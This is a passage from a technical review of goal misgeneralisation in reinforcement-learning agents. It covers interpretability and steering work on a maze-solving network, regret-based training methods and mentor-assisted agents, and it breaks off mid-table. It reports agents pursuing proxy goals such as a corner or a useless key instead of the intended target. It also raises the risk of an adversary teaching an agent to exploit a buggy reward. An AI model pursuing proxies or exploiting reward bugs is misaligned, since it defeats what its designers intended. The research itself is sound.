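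This measure separates unwillingness from inability, but only for the goal the researcher has in mind. When the target on the five-by-five grid is moved to (1,4), policy B walks efficiently to the old location but would score about zero, as would an agent that moved at random. To detect a wrong goal, the researcher would have to guess what it was and calculate the return for it too.

### Can anyone measure this objectively?

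Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind can be objective. They point out that if the grid contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to seek cheese as any other. This example isn't very damaging to MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which is zero for any goal the agent can't affect.

Their objection about the level of detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any piece, or food in general, and each added detail defines a slightly different goal. Similarly, a mouse that runs to the corner might be heading for the corner square itself or for any cheese near it. The researcher chooses which candidate goals to consider, and no experiment can test goals that nobody has thought of.

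This makes the result relative to a list, but not a matter of taste. Langosco and colleagues distinguish two kinds of ambiguity in a reward function, following Amin and Singh (2016). Some reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every situation, as when one doubles every reward in the other, so the choice between them makes no difference. Others lead to the same behaviour only in the situations observed so far, and an experimenter can separate them with a new situation. "Corner square" and "cheese near the corner" are of the second kind, because cheese placed two squares off the route, close to the corner, would tell them apart.

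The number of such tests is unlimited, however, and each result can have more than one cause. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B moved through grids presented as text. Its performance did not change significantly when they reflected or rotated the grids or swapped the start with the goal. The model was therefore not relying on a preference for a particular location, but it also had no training in these grids that would have given it one.

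A useless object did affect the model. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, which had two equally short routes to the goal and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs in these grids, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key, but with about 100 runs of each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

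These figures don't show whether the model had a weak goal of collecting keys or mistakenly treated a key as necessary, since either would produce the same detours. Comparing the model's moves with the shortest path can also count a move as a mistake when it is a sensible step towards where the model has wrongly located the goal. Arghal and colleagues therefore also tried to read from the model's internal activations where it placed itself and the goal, and compared its moves with that map instead of the real one.

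## Inside a maze network that sometimes takes the cheese

A mouse that runs past the cheese to the corner may have failed to detect the cheese, or may have detected it and gone to the corner anyway. Its route looks the same in both cases. To find out more, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internal activations of one of the maze networks trained by Langosco and colleagues, and reported the work in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*.

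The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. It receives a picture of the whole maze, has no memory, and either moves the mouse in one of four directions or keeps it in place. The mouse always starts in the bottom left. During training, the cheese was on a random free square in the top right five-by-five region.

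### When the mouse takes the cheese

The analysis focuses on mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. Because only one route connects any two squares, a mouse that stays on the corner path never touches the cheese, and mice should rarely reach it by accident.

Mini and colleagues ran the network once in each of 10,000 mazes. They discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in its training region, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these. In many of the others it went to the top right corner, and in some it reached neither. In one maze it was three squares from the cheese and still went to the corner.

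The team then tried to predict the outcome from the maze's layout using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. Three distances had stable effects, and the mouse was less likely to take the cheese when any of them was larger. Together they correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4% of mazes not used to fit the regression. The table shows how the accuracy changes when one distance is left out.

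| Measurements used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict that the mouse gets the cheese) | 71.4% |
| All three distances | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance from cheese to top right corner | 75.9% |
| Without the number of steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from the distance between the cheese and the corner. This fits the earlier suggestion that the network heads for the top right and then looks for cheese.

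Mini and colleagues also conclude that seeing cheese nearby attracts the mouse, even if the walk to it is long. An agent that weighed only discounted reward would count steps and ignore straight-line distance, since a wall can turn a gap of two squares into a long detour. The evidence for this attraction is weaker, because the two distances from the decision square are strongly correlated (0.89) and leaving out the straight-line distance lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

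### The networks trained with other regions

Mini and colleagues also examined 15 networks from Langosco and colleagues' region-size series. The two with the smallest regions did not pursue cheese outside the top right five-by-five area, so the team left them out and repeated the regression for the other 13, using about 550 mazes for each.

In all 13 networks, the mouse was less likely to take the cheese if it was far from the corner or many steps from the decision square. The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square was less consistent. It was negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in one. Attraction to cheese that is close in a straight line may therefore be peculiar to some networks, while the influence of the corner is general. The corner still had an influence in the network trained with the largest region, 15 by 15 squares, which covers more than a third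 of the biggest mazes.

### Why the researchers speak of several goals

Mini and colleagues infer that the network pursues several goals and that the maze determines which one is active. The same network can navigate competently to both the cheese and the corner, and the maze's layout helps predict which it will go to, which would not be true if it chose at random.

The network's choices between the cheese and the corner are predictable, so they aren't random, but they could still come from a single fixed trade-off. Suppose the network gave every location one score, which was higher near the corner and higher at the cheese, and moved towards the best score within reach. The mouse would sometimes go to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, even though the network always followed the same rule. Whether this counts as one goal or two is partly a matter of definition. It is more useful to ask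 whether the two influences have separate parts in the network, so that an experimenter can change one without changing the other.

Trim and Grayston (2024) provide some independent evidence of a pull towards the corner even without cheese. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, they analysed a network trained on generated mazes, which consistently moved towards the top right even when the maze had no goal object.

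### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers called activations, for a total of 32,768 per picture. Positions in the grid correspond roughly to positions in the picture, and one cell covers about one and a half maze squares in each direction.

In channel 55, the activations are positive around the cheese and mostly slightly negative elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese in the picture, the positive patch moved with it. They looked through all the channels and found 11 that followed the cheese this way.

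A channel can follow the cheese without having any effect on what the mouse does, so the team tested the effect by swapping activations between mazes:

1. Run the network on maze A and note the likeliest action at the decision square.
2. Run it on maze B, which has different walls, and record the activations of the 11 channels.
3. Run it on maze A again, but replace those 11 channels with the recording from maze B, and see whether the likeliest action has changed.

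If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. If the cheese is in different places, the mouse should behave as if the cheese in maze A had moved. Across 200 mazes, the mouse's most likely action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place.

The 11% means either that the channels carry something besides the cheese's location or that small errors in the swap can change close decisions. The 40% is also lower than might be expected, but this is harmless, because moving the cheese often shouldn't change the first step from the decision square, for example if the new location lies in the same direction.

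A second measurement in the appendix gives weaker support. The team averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes and compared the 11 channels with 11 others picked at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese matters for the first group and not for the second, as expected. But on a strict reading of the hypothesis, replacing the 11 channels should have almost no effect when the cheese is in the same place. Instead, it has a larger effect than replacing the others. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked channels with a large influence on behaviour in general. They also point out that an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones.

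In at least some mazes, the network probably detects the cheese and goes to the corner anyway, much as Packard and McGaugh's rats made the old turn although they still remembered the place. The 11 channels still track the cheese's position when it is far from the corner, where the mouse tends to ignore it. When the team swapped in those channels from a maze with cheese in such a place, the mouse typically went to the corner too.

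### Writing a location into the network

If the rest of the network uses channel 55 to locate the cheese, writing a false location into the channel should redirect the mouse. Mini and colleagues changed one of 32,768 activations, setting a single cell in channel 55 to +5.5, and let the network finish its calculation as usual. In many mazes, the mouse then ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited cell.

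It did not work everywhere. The further a location was from the path between the start and the top right corner, the harder it was to send the mouse there. To measure this, the team removed the cheese from the maze and calculated the probability that the mouse would take each correct step on the way to a chosen square. They then took the geometric mean,

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t),

so that long and short paths could be compared. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average over all squares was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55. With a smaller edit of +1.0 to all 11 channels it was 0.695.

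These averages are easy to misread as success rates. If the mouse had a 0.695 probability of taking each correct step, it would complete a 20-step path without deviating in only 0.07% of runs. At 0.95 per step, it would do so in 36%. The averages combine squares that are easy to reach with squares the mouse almost never goes to, so they are more useful for comparing edits than for judging how well any one edit works.

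Placing real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of following the cheese, outside the 11 channels or in aspects of those channels that the edit doesn't reproduce.

The size of the edit is another reason for caution. The team chose +5.5 by trying different values on one maze, and an unnaturally strong signal may change behaviour by a route the network doesn't normally use. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found a clear case of this in two language models. The edits that changed the models' answers were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical natural difference between the two tasks, and edits of natural size did little. The swaps between mazes are better evidence of how the maze network normally works, because they use only activations from real mazes.

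### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The team's first successful edit was simpler than either of these and didn't require knowing which channels mattered. With the mouse at the start, they ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, then subtracted the second set of activations from the first. This gave them the cheese vector, a list of 32,768 differences, which they subtracted from the network's activations at every step of a run.

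Subtracting the cheese vector has to work at the starting square, because "with cheese" minus ("with cheese" minus "without cheese") leaves exactly the activations for a maze without cheese. Once the mouse has moved, the terms no longer cancel. Turner, who supervised the project, illustrates this with a layer of two activations. If these are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the cheese vector is (1, 1). Suppose that at a later square they would be (2, 5) with cheese and (1.5, 3.5) without. Subtracting the vector gives (1, 4), which matches neither case, so the network isn't guaranteed to behave sensibly.

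In 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding the vector had almost no effect.

The top-right vector came from team member Peli Grietzer's observation that the mouse was more strongly drawn to the top right if there was a path to the extreme top right square. That square is walled off in many mazes, so the team edited one to open a path and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. Adding this vector in ordinary mazes made the mouse more likely to go to the top right, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there.

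Turner also varied the strength of the top-right vector. Adding half of it sometimes had a smaller effect than adding all of it, while adding 20 times the vector ruined the mouse's navigation. The vector had less effect in small mazes. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector in the same run weakened one influence and strengthened the other. This is the best evidence that the two influences are at least partly separate.

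He could not explain why the reverse operations failed. For the cheese vector, the team had a plausible idea, which was that subtracting it hides the cheese. If the network already detects the cheese, a stronger signal that cheese is there adds nothing. Several results support this:

- A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place.
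- In some mazes, the mouse behaved exactly as it did when the team removed the cheese from the picture.
- In a few mazes its behaviour differed from that, so hiding the cheese is not the whole effect.

The same idea could explain the top-right vector, though this is conjecture. An ordinary maze has no path to the extreme top-right corner. Adding the vector would make the network respond as if the path were there, and subtracting it would remove a signal that is already absent.

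| Vector | In an ordinary maze | Subtracting it | Adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | The cheese is visible | Hides the cheese | Little effect, since the cheese is already visible |
| Top-right | The path to the extreme corner is missing | Little effect, since there is no path to hide | Adds the appearance of a path |

One of the failed transfers fits this account. A top-right vector from a small maze, added in a large one, sent the mouse to the middle of the large maze. A small maze has padding around it, so its top right corner is probably near the middle of the picture. A vector that marks that place as reachable should send the mouse there. Mini and colleagues suggest instead that the network represents how important it is to go to the top right, and that the vector raises this priority. But then it is hard to see why subtracting the vector wouldn't lower it.

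The cheese vector also worked in nearly all of the 14 networks trained with the cheese in other regions. Turner had predicted, with 80% confidence, that it would clearly work in at least 7. The network trained with the cheese always on the same square had no cheese-seeking to remove, and the result for the 2-by-2 region was ambiguous because that network rarely detoured to reach the cheese.

### A map of the cheese or a wish for it

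The team described channel 55 as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese. A reader of their online write-up asked why it wasn't simply the network's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese changes the channel, and it should also change an agent's belief about the cheese's location. A person who wants cheese and hears that it is in the kitchen will go there, but only their belief has changed.

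The team gave two replies. The first was that the channels are not interchangeable. Editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, while editing channel 55 had a wider effect, so each channel might trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. The second was that any motivation must be made of parts that are not themselves motivations. On this view, a circuit that draws the mouse to wherever the cheese appears to be is the motivation, and changing the apparent location is one way to redirect it.

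The second reply makes a reasonable point about words but leaves the practical issue unresolved. The reader accepted that editing a belief can redirect an agent but doubted that this would give control over a more capable one, and the team agreed. An agent that makes complicated plans might respond to a false belief in ways the experimenter can't foresee. For example, no obvious false belief would reliably make it put the red balls in the blue basket.

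The evidence favours the reader's interpretation of the edits. The channels track the cheese's position, the cheese vector works only near that position, and subtracting the vector often has the same effect as deleting the cheese from the image. None of these experiments changed what the mouse looks for while keeping the maze as it appears to the mouse the same.

Researchers could settle the question, for example, by training an agent in mazes that contain both cheese and a gem at random places, with a coloured border that shows which of them earns the reward. They could then present the same maze twice, with a different border each time. The objects would be in the same places, so channels that only map the objects should have the same activations. Any activations that differed would be candidates for representing the goal, except those that only register the border's colour.

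The next step would be to test the edit itself by copying those activations from a "gem" run into a "cheese" run and then moving the gem. If the mouse went to the gem's new location, the edit would have changed which object it seeks, but if it went to the old one, the edit would only have inserted a location.

The post *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* describes a related design without the border. Every level contains a blue key, a purple key and a third key of another colour, and the episode ends when the agent picks one up. Purple earns the high reward for some rounds of training, then blue, then purple again. The scenes stay the same, so a researcher can look for what changes in the network when the reward changes. Brown and Young's maze agents might also be suitable for this, because the two-stage agents began as copies of one-stage agents and then trained with different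 targets.

Another reader of the team's write-up suggested subtracting the cheese vector at each layer in turn. In the early layers, this should simply erase the cheese from the picture. The first layer where the subtraction stopped working might be where the network has begun to choose its moves.

### Separating "what" from "where" in a robot

Researchers have done something close to the copying step with a robot arm. In *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), a network controls the arm based on camera pictures and a written instruction, such as an order to pick up an apple. With two objects at opposite ends of a table, the researchers tried to make the arm reach for the one that the instruction did not name.

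They found three places where an edit could do this. Editing the early activations for the object's name changed what the robot was looking for. Editing the middle-layer activations for parts of the picture changed where it perceived each object. A late edit changed the position it was reaching for. All three edits produced similar first movements, so watching the arm would not have revealed which edit the researchers had made.

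They tested the edit to the name further by having the robot carry out the whole task, using the same edit in every trial but putting the objects and a basket in new random positions each time. With their preferred method of choosing what to edit, the robot went for the substituted object in all 60 trials and put it in the basket in 93.3% of them. Because the same edit worked wherever the object was, it can't be a false belief about the object's location.

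The edit may still only give the robot a false belief about its instruction, while its standing goal may be to do what it is told. The maze network receives no instruction and has had the same task throughout its training, so there may be no activation that represents "cheese" as opposed to "gem", and its preference may exist only in the weights between layers.

### An agent with several targets in a fixed order

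An agent whose target changes during an episode must work out from each image what to pursue next. A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town studied such an agent in the standard version of Heist, the maze game that Langosco and colleagues had modified for their keys and chests. Levels have up to three locked doors, and the agent must collect the blue, green and red keys in that order before it can reach a gem. The network had only five convolutional layers and completed nearly every level after training for about 800 million steps.

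The researcher first looked for an equivalent of the cheese channels by replaying the same run through a T-shaped maze four times, each time with a different object at the end of one arm. The same channels responded to all four objects, with none reserved for just one. Their average activations rose and fell together, though at different levels. The correlations between these curves averaged 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth.

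The next test used a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time. In training, it had needed the blue key before the others, so, like Langosco's agent, it went for keys that were no longer useful.

The researcher then added the same number to every activation in the fourth layer.

| Number added | First object collected |
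|---|---|
| 0 | Blue key in 93% of runs |
| +4.8 | Green key in 94% of runs |
| −5.8 | Red key in 52% of runs |

The agent could still navigate after these edits. The study's explanation for the switch to green is that strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit, and rise towards zero as it collects the objects there. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. Adding a positive number therefore makes the activations resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key has gone and the green key is the right target.

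If this explanation is correct, the edit again works by changing a belief, this time about how far the game has progressed. But the explanation doesn't account for why a negative number leads to the red key. In the second layer, adding +0.30 sent the agent to the red key in 75% of runs, so the sign of the number doesn't predict which key the agent will go to. Researchers can redirect the agent this way only after trying many values.

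A second edit gave clearer results. When the researcher zeroed the activations corresponding to three arms of the cross, the agent went to the fourth arm every time. It still avoided the zeroed areas after the objects had swapped arms, so by this test the edit acts on places rather than objects. Changing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough.

The evidence comes from one game and a deliberately small network, and mostly from a single snapshot taken during training. Adding a number to a whole layer pushes activations outside their normal range, and according to the study, this may work through a different mechanism from the one the agent normally uses to pick its target. Setting activations to zero avoids this problem because they are often zero anyway.

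### Looking for goals in the weights

In *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a researcher looked for goals in a larger agent and did not find them in its activations. The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Its network has about 5 million weights and, unlike the maze network, keeps a record of past observations.

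The researcher trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict from the network's activations what the agent was about to pursue. The probes were accurate, but probes that used only the raw observation were just as accurate. In Craftax, the agent's surroundings and possessions often make it clear what to do next, so accurate probes do not show that the network represents a goal. Using the probes to edit the activations did not change what the agent pursued.

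Editing the weights was more successful. The researcher trained copies of the agent further with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows, then transferred some of the changed weights into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original to do as well on the new task as the retrained copy.

This changes what the agent does in the same surroundings, so it is closer to a change of goal than anything in the maze experiments. But the transplanted weights came from new training, so they don't show that the original agent stored its goals in the same place. The researcher thinks the transplants strengthened task-specific reflexes, such as going for coal when coal is near. Each new target required its own retrained copy, and the researcher found no common set of weights that could direct the agent to an arbitrary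 goal.

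## Training so that location stops standing in for the goal

Changing a trained network's goal takes a lot of trial and error, so it would be simpler to train the network on the right goal from the start. The obvious method is to move the target during training. This works if the designer knows which feature coincides with the target and can vary it freely. Otherwise, the levels that would expose a proxy may be rare in training, and the agent can do very well without learning anything from them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked how common these levels have to be, and whether a training program can pick them out automatically.

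### How an average hides a wrong goal

Standard reinforcement learning maximises the expected return over a fixed mix of training levels. If Λ is a mix of levels, V(π, Λ) is the return that policy π earns on average in levels drawn from it. The alternative uses regret, which is how much less a policy earns in a level than the best possible policy would:

G(π, θ) = max over π* of V(π*, θ) − V(π, θ).

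The regret for a mix, G(π, Λ), is the average over its levels.

Suppose a program generates 1,000 mazes, with the cheese in the corner in 990 of them and elsewhere in the other 10. The cheese is always 12 steps from the mouse. With a discount factor of 0.999, the best possible return in each maze is 0.999¹¹, or about 0.989. The table compares three policies. The clumsy policy reaches the cheese in every maze but takes ten extra steps. The corner-seeker always goes straight to the corner, so it misses the cheese in the 10 mazes where it is elsewhere.

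| Policy | Return, cheese in corner (990 mazes) | Return, cheese elsewhere (10 mazes) | Average return | Highest regret in any maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0 |
| Clumsy cheese-seeker | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.010 |
| Corner-seeker | 0.989 | 0 | 0.979 | 0.989 |

The clumsy cheese-seeker and the corner-seeker have the same average return to three decimal places. Training can produce either one if it stops once the policy is within 0.01 of the best average return. Some tolerance is unavoidable because no real training run reaches the exact optimum.

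The first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues generalises the example. Returns lie between 0 and 1. A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are distinguishing, so a policy that is perfect for the proxy can lose more than C in each of them. Training stops within ε of the best average. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that satisfies

V(π, Λ_train) ≥ max V(·, Λ_train) − ε,

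pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, and earns there

V(π, Λ_deploy) < max V(·, Λ_deploy) − βC.

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in every level. In distinguishing levels, it does so in a way that loses more than C on the intended goal. In all other levels, pursuing the proxy perfectly is also perfect for the intended goal, so the policy loses nothing. It therefore loses at most 1 in a share α of the training levels, which averages at most ε over all training levels, but it loses more than C in a share β of the deployment levels.

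The theorem shows that training may accept such a policy, but not that training will produce it, which depends on the network's inductive bias. It also doesn't show that a share above ε is safe, because a policy that ignores the cheese in only a tenth of the distinguishing levels loses a tenth as much. Excluding that policy takes about ten times as many of these levels, or more exact training.

### Judging a policy by its worst levels

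The two imperfect policies are no longer tied in the last column of the table, where the corner-seeker's highest regret is about a hundred times the clumsy policy's. Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend an objective that uses this difference, called minimax expected regret. Under this objective, the best policy is the one with the lowest expected regret on the mix of levels that is worst for it.

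In practice, a second program, called the adversary, chooses training levels to try to maximize the agent's regret. If the agent always heads for the corner, the adversary gets the most regret by showing it only mazes with the cheese elsewhere. In the example, this raises the agent's average regret from 0.01 to 0.989. Going to the corner then earns no reward, so training strongly favors following the cheese.

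According to the second theorem, if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest that any policy can achieve, then

V(π, Λ_deploy) ≥ max V(·, Λ_deploy) − ε.

The proof is short:

1. If the policy can see which level it is in, one policy can be optimal in every level at once. Its regret is zero everywhere, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero.
2. The trained policy's worst-case regret is therefore at most ε.
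3. The deployment mix is one of the mixes the adversary could have chosen, so the policy's regret there is also at most ε.
4. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible return, so the policy falls at most ε short in deployment.

This result does not depend on the proxy or on the share of distinguishing levels, so the guarantee covers even proxies that nobody has thought of. The converse also holds: a policy that stays within ε of the best return on every possible mix must have a worst-case regret of at most ε. If an imperfect adversary comes within δ of the highest possible regret, the guarantee weakens only by δ, and the policy may lose up to ε + δ in deployment.

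The first step of the proof fails if the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose some mazes have two closed doors with the cheese behind one of them. In the worst case, no policy can do better than picking a door at random, which gives a regret of about 0.5. The worst-case objective then gives the agent no reason to reduce its regret in other mazes below 0.5, so the agent could keep missing the cheese in almost half of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refined objective that would then reduce regret in the remaining mazes.

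Training doesn't work when the adversary selects for low returns instead of high regret, although such an adversary would be simpler to build. The lowest returns come from mazes in which walls cut off the cheese. When the researchers tried this method in their corner maze, about 80% of the adversary's stored levels were unsolvable in most runs, compared with about 18% of the ordinary training levels. The agents did badly even with the cheese in its usual place. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, because no policy could have done better, so an adversary that selects for high regret soon discards it.

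### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. All three use 13-by-13 mazes in which each square has a 25% chance of being a wall, and episodes last at most 128 steps. The network receives the maze as a stack of yes-or-no grids, one for the walls, one for the mouse and so on, so low image resolution can't make objects disappear.

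In "cheese in the corner", the cheese is in the top left corner in ordinary levels and anywhere in the maze in distinguishing ones.

In "cheese on a dish", the proxy is an object. In ordinary levels, the cheese and a dish are on the same square, which can be anywhere. In distinguishing levels, they are on separate squares, and the episode ends when the mouse reaches either one. The researchers encoded the dish's position in six channels and the cheese's in one, to make the dish easier to learn.

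"Keys and chests" keeps the basic rules of the original game. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. This classification is approximate, because a detour for an extra key is sometimes worthwhile and some layouts put all the keys on the way to the chests.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in 10, and also trained agents with 0% and 100% for comparison. In the main test, they ran every agent on distinguishing levels.

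### How the training programs choose levels

Domain randomisation is the ordinary method. It draws new levels from the fixed mix, and the agent learns from all of them.

Prioritised level replay, or PLR, keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it draws new levels from the mix, estimates the agent's regret in them and stores those with the highest estimates. In other rounds the agent trains on stored levels, and in the version used in these experiments it learns only from those. PLR can replay a distinguishing level many times, but only after drawing one from the mix.

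After each round of training, ACCEL also creates new levels by making 12 small changes to the levels it has just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's start. It stores the new levels that have high regret. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In the corner maze, for example, they never moved the cheese. But once ACCEL found a maze with the cheese in an unusual place, it could fill its store with variations of that maze.

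Both methods require the agent's regret, which depends on the best possible return. In a small maze, a shortest-path calculation gives that return exactly. More complicated environments usually have no such calculation, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested an estimate of regret, the highest return the agent has earned in a level minus its current average return there.

This estimate misses some of the most important levels. If the mouse has never found the cheese in a maze, its highest return and its current average are both zero, so the estimated regret is zero even though the true regret is close to 1. The estimate becomes useful only after the mouse has found the cheese by accident.

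### What the experiments found

| Environment | Domain randomisation | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Misgeneralised until about 10% of levels were distinguishing | All coped at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | Coped from about 1% | Coped at lower shares |
| Keys and chests | Misgeneralised until about 10% | ACCEL coped at every share above zero with exact regret, but did worse than domain randomisation with estimated regret |

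The low scores in these tests could have reflected lost ability instead of a wrong goal. To check, the researchers rescored the same runs by rewarding the proxy, for example with +1 for reaching the corner. Agents that did badly on the intended goal did well on the proxy, and they were also competent in ordinary levels. For keys and chests, where the proxy is hard to define, the researchers measured the average number of keys the mouse carried.

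ACCEL with exact regret produced the most impressive result, working in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Under the published settings, 200 million training steps correspond to about 6,100 rounds of 256 mazes. ACCEL draws about one batch of new mazes per round, or 1.6 million in total, so it would have drawn only about 16 distinguishing mazes. Domain randomisation would have drawn about as many, but it used each only once.

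ACCEL with estimated regret failed on keys and chests because chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels. Suppose a level has three chests within reach, and the mouse has never opened more than one of them. If it still opens one, at about the same time as before, its estimated regret is close to zero, even though it misses about two thirds of the possible reward. The adversary therefore gave these levels low scores and filled its store with others. ACCEL can also copy levels, which made the problem worse than it was for PLR. Researchers are still working on better estimates, for example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

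The regret-based methods also take about twice as long as domain randomisation, because they run the agent in many levels just to measure its regret. In the two cheese games, a training run took about 80 minutes rather than 40. To make the comparison fairer, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained the agent for longer with domain randomisation in cheese on a dish. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, the agent gradually stopped misgeneralising as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, since longer training should bring the agent closer to the best average. But when distinguishing levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomisation did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

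The researchers took one maze layout and placed the cheese on each of 122 squares in turn. Agents trained with the more advanced methods found it in more places, but some had blind spots, isolated squares where they failed. A blind spot of one or two squares would barely affect an average over random cheese positions.

### Why there is no safe percentage

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare their thresholds with the CoinRun experiment, where they say misplacing the coin in 2% of training levels was enough to "prevent" goal misgeneralisation. That word is probably too strong, since one reader of the original chart saw a fall to about a third. Still, CoinRun agents improved a great deal at 2%, while the corner maze agents kept misgeneralising at that share.

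Reaching the goal by accident doesn't explain this difference. A CoinRun agent that runs to the right collects about half of the misplaced coins anyway, so its proxy fails in fewer than half of these levels. A mouse on its way to the corner crosses perhaps a tenth of the open squares in a 13 by 13 maze, so its proxy fails in nearly all the distinguishing mazes. On this basis, the mouse should have needed fewer distinguishing levels than the CoinRun agent.

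The length of failed runs is a more likely explanation. In CoinRun, long failed runs at the wall may have given the few misplaced coins extra weight in training. In the grid worlds, each round of training used 128 steps from each of 256 mazes. If a maze restarted when the mouse finished early, as these settings suggest, a failed run in one maze took up no more of the training than several successful runs in another. The two experiments also used different games and presented the picture differently, so this remains a guess.

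Robustness also depends on how the level is encoded for the network. When the researchers encoded the dish in one channel instead of six, all the methods, including domain randomisation, were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were very rare. Extra channels made domain randomisation much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The 1% threshold for this game therefore partly reflects the choice of six channels. The result also supports the earlier finding, from mazes with coloured lines and gems, that the input format can determine which feature an agent follows.

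The share of training levels that must separate the goal from its usual location depends on the game, the input format and the amount of training. Mixing in 2% of such levels worked in CoinRun, but it may not work elsewhere.

### What the designer still has to supply

The regret-based methods have an advantage over moving the target by hand because researchers don't have to specify the proxy or the levels that expose it. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues state two assumptions that limit this advantage.

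One condition is that the training program can produce levels that distinguish the goal from its usual location. In the main experiments, no method could increase the share of such levels when the original mix contained none. In a further experiment, the researchers let ACCEL's edits move the cheese to a random square. The agent then learned the intended goal, even though every level in the original mix had the cheese in the corner. This worked because the cheese's position was among the things an edit could change. The designer no longer has to know that position matters, but still has to build a generator that can vary it. That is easy in a grid and much harder for a system whose surroundings include people and other software.

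Even when the misplaced cheese in training was always within a small region around the corner, the adversaries still favoured those levels, and in some cases the agents then found cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomisation did badly whatever the size of the region.

The other assumption is that the reward is correct in levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy. Designers usually check a reward in ordinary situations, and it is most likely to be wrong in unusual ones. If a bug gave a large reward for unwanted behaviour in a few strange levels, an agent that behaved properly there would have high regret. An adversary that looks for high regret would then keep showing the agent those levels until it learned to exploit the bug. The games in these experiments have simple rewards, so they don't test how serious this problem is.

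Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope the approach will improve as AI becomes more capable, since a more capable adversary should be better at finding or inventing levels that expose a wrong goal. Their results are consistent with this, because the more advanced methods mostly did better. But a more powerful way of choosing levels needs an equally good measure of regret, as ACCEL's failure on keys and chests shows.

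### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

If the designer can't produce levels that distinguish the goal from its usual location before deployment, an expert could supply the missing information during deployment. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on the ordinary game and a second agent, the expert, with the coin in random positions. During the test, the first agent could ask the expert for help at any step, and the expert then chose the action. They ran each method on 1,000 levels.

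The researchers first had the agent ask for help whenever it was unsure what to do, for example when even its most probable action had an unusually low probability. This helped, but the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there, and rarely when it passed the coin.

They then used a program that flags unusual inputs, applied either to the picture or to the activations near the end of the agent's network, and this worked somewhat better. But an agent that asked at random moments did better than those that asked when unsure, and about as well as those that used the flagging program. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the agent has run past the coin.

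To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues used the test levels to train two more networks to decide when to ask. One received the picture, and the other received only the first agent's activations.

| Input to the network that decides when to ask | Asked when the coin was in view | Asked when it was not |
|---|---|---|
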